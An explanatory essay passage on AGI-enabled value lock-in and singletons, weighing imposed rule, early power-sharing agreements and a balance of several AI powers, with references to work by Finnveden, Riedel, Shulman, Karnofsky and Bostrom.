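Past empires fell partly because rulers died, successors had different goals, and officials pursued their own interests. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AI could store many digital copies of its goals. It could also keep an early version of the AI in storage and consult it whenever later versions disagreed about what the founders meant. With enough economic and military power to defend itself, the institution could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. The three claimed that this would be technologically feasible, not that it was likely.

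Digital copying is very reliable. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. But more copies can't correct a mistake they all share, such as a badly worded original goal. The argument also assumes that developers learn how to make AI pursue the goals they intend.

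*What is lock-in?* quotes Riedel's definition that values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton and its values don't change. A singleton can therefore last without locking in any particular values. In a democratic world republic, for example, voters could keep changing the laws while nobody outside could threaten the government.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by Riedel and that Hanson had criticized it on his blog. The later paper gives a much more detailed argument, but no institution has yet tested it. Small risks also add up over long periods. A government with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand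 years.

Better surveillance would make a singleton more stable, but Bostrom thought that widespread cryptography might make centralised control harder. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026 would help a ruler who wanted to read everyone's messages, though newer encryption seems to be free of them. A tyrannical singleton would be a serious concern even if it lasted two centuries rather than millions of years.

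### Imposed, agreed, or several powers

A winner could impose its rule by forcing every other country to shut down its AI programme. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that some people who expect an AI race to have a winner would prefer a gentler approach, in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and then presses other countries to accept limits on who may have advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner would offer China and other rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. The rivals would sign because they had already lost the race, and if Wendt is right, their loyalty would then depend on whether they felt the winner treated them as equals. It would also depend on whether the winner kept its promises once it no longer needed to.

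An agreement made before anyone has won could be fairer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that deals to share power may be possible only if people work on them before the explosion starts. Timing matters because a state will demand more as its chance of winning rises. Under the square-root rule from earlier, a state with a 50% chance of winning everything should accept any certain share above 25%, but at 90% it should insist on at least 81%. A deal would still be possible then, but its rivals would get at most 19%, which is much closer to a surrender.

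Even an early agreement has to settle who gives up their weapons first, the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Bostrom thought a catastrophe might produce the necessary support, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. But neither disarmed the great powers, and a catastrophe caused by superintelligence might leave no one able to negotiate.

The alternative is a world with several AI powers, none of which can disarm the others. It would keep the competition and freedom to leave that help correct bad governments, and no state would have to trust another with its survival. But the arms race would continue, with some risk of war every year. The Cold War gives mixed evidence about how dangerous this would be. Great powers fought in only three wars in 44 years, but Wohlforth notes that many scholars think the superpowers' rivalry made regional conflicts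 far deadlier.

Several AI powers would balance each other only if secure nuclear forces survived and no country's AI gained too large a lead. Spreading data centres and advanced models among more countries would help, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse them. Such a balance is still easier to reach than an agreed singleton, because it resembles the present order and no country has to disarm first.
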